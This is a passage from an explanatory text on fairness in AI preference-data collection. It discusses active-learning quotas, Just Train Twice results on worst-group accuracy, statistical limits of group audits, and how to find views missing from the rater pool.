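The same rule would stop collecting labels on an evenly split holiday question once they no longer improved the model. But it can also leave some people out. In a four-country example from Cai and colleagues, average performance is highest when no data is bought from two of the countries. In one of those two, where data costs twice as much, performance falls from 19.7 under sampling by land area to 17.3, while the four-country average rises from 18.4 to 21.4. The rule could also give up on a value after five labels when the model needs fifty to improve.

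Some quotas could apply to sources instead of demographic groups. A source could be a rater or a community, if the dataset records it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) analyses a model that relies on a reliable cue with weight a and a misleading cue with weight b. In the majority's data the cues agree, so examples lie about a + b from the model's boundary. In the minority's data they conflict, and the distance is about |a − b|. Uncertainty sampling picks examples near the boundary, so it favours the minority, but the advantage is very small if the model has barely learned the reliable cue. With a at 0.1 and b at 2, for example, the distances are 2.1 and 1.9. Scoring whole sources by their average uncertainty solves this when each source has plenty of data, because even a small difference in averages then puts the minority sources first.

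Some kinds of fairness do not suit preference learning. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) chooses data that is informative about a target but reveals little about how the target relates to a sensitive attribute, such as skin colour. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than random data. The approach makes sense for insurance risk, which is the paper's example. But if members of a religious minority want different replies than other people do, data that hides the relationship between religion and preferences could hide their preferences too.

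### Finding groups from the model's mistakes

When nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can look for them among the examples the model gets wrong. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model briefly, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second model, counting each of those examples several times. Stopping the first model early matters because a large network that fits every example leaves no errors to collect. The table gives the worst-served group's accuracy, in per cent.

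| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Worst-group training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Neglected groups were overrepresented among the errors. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the errors. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group barely changed the result, so the method works mainly by changing the mix of groups.

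This method partly returns the choice to the learner, because the learner's mistakes determine which comparisons count more. In the example pool, the first model misclassifies all 150 comparisons about informed refusal and all 50 misrecorded ones. Counting each of these ten times gives the misrecorded comparisons the weight of 500. If they resemble the 800 correct comparisons about friendly tone, the second model gives the friendlier reply a probability of 800/1,300, or 0.62, instead of 0.94. At a weight above 16, it would prefer the less friendly reply. The method also needs labels to find mistakes, so it can't help the retired nurse if nobody has labelled conversations like hers.

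Giving the learner more control lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues updated the list of errors as the second model trained. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data to 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

The results also depend on a validation set in which people have labelled the groups. Developers use it to choose settings such as the extra weight and when to stop training. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are lower than those for ordinary training with settings chosen for the worst group. The validation set can be small, since about 120 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone has to know which groups to label.

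Later methods haven't removed this dependence. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains most of a network on one part of the data and its final layer on another. The method compared well with Just Train Twice, including when only the validation set had group labels. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), wrongly inferred groups can undermine the second stage of such methods.

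### Audits

An audit needs a random test set that wasn't used to select data, choose settings or decide when to stop. But if a group makes up 2% of the population, only about 20 of 1,000 random test comparisons will come from it, and a measured accuracy of 70% for that group has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Camilleri and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a measured fairness gap and the true one, which depends on the number of examples in the smallest combination of group and label. Even with 1,000 examples spread equally over four combinations, the bound at 95% confidence is 2.75, which is too large to be informative because the gap can't exceed 1.

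Sampling the test set by group costs less. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of each group's average and variability after every observation, then chooses the next group to keep the overall noise low. For equally precise estimates, a group the model gets right half the time needs about 2.8 times as many test labels as one it gets right 90% of the time. The model's confidence doesn't affect which group is chosen.

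Testing only whether a model treats groups differently can be even easier. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) points out that an auditor who knows two matched people received the same prediction doesn't need to know what it was. But a model that urges treatment on every informed patient, whatever their background, would pass this test. Checking how a model handles each value requires separate test cases, such as pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the patient understands the risks.

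Auditors can also examine the training data. Cai and colleagues suggest that an auditor set a weight for each group and estimate how much better the developer's dataset could have scored within its budget. A large difference suggests that the developer had other priorities. The comparison requires estimates of how much the model's performance for each group improves with more data, which are hardest to get for small groups.

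Someone should also read a random sample of the comparisons removed by filters such as Selective DPO, which lowered some mathematics scores. Suppose a filter removes 30,000 comparisons, and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random and finds none about informed refusal. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of the removed comparisons, or 900, could still be about informed refusal.

Reading examples can reveal faults in the data that no score would. Hassan and Alikhani checked 100 of their model's errors on hate speech by hand. Some were annotators' mistakes, and others came from the dataset's categories. There was no category for racism against Asians, so annotators filed it under "Other", while the model put it in the category for people of colour. Hassan and Alikhani didn't test whether correcting these faults improved the model.

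### People missing from the pool

All of these safeguards work only with comparisons that somebody has collected. If no rater holds a certain view, no number of random queries will find it. A quota for that view would stay empty, and a test set drawn from the same pool would show no errors on it. The safeguards also miss replies that the model never writes. Group labels can hide missing views too, because people who live in a country's capital could fill the whole quota for that country.

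Finding such gaps requires information from outside the pool. A developer can compare the raters with a census or with the system's users, recruit the people who are missing, and ask them to write the replies they would have wanted. But Cai and colleagues note that some data can't be expanded responsibly, such as records of people's dealings with the police, and that privacy may sometimes matter more than a better model.
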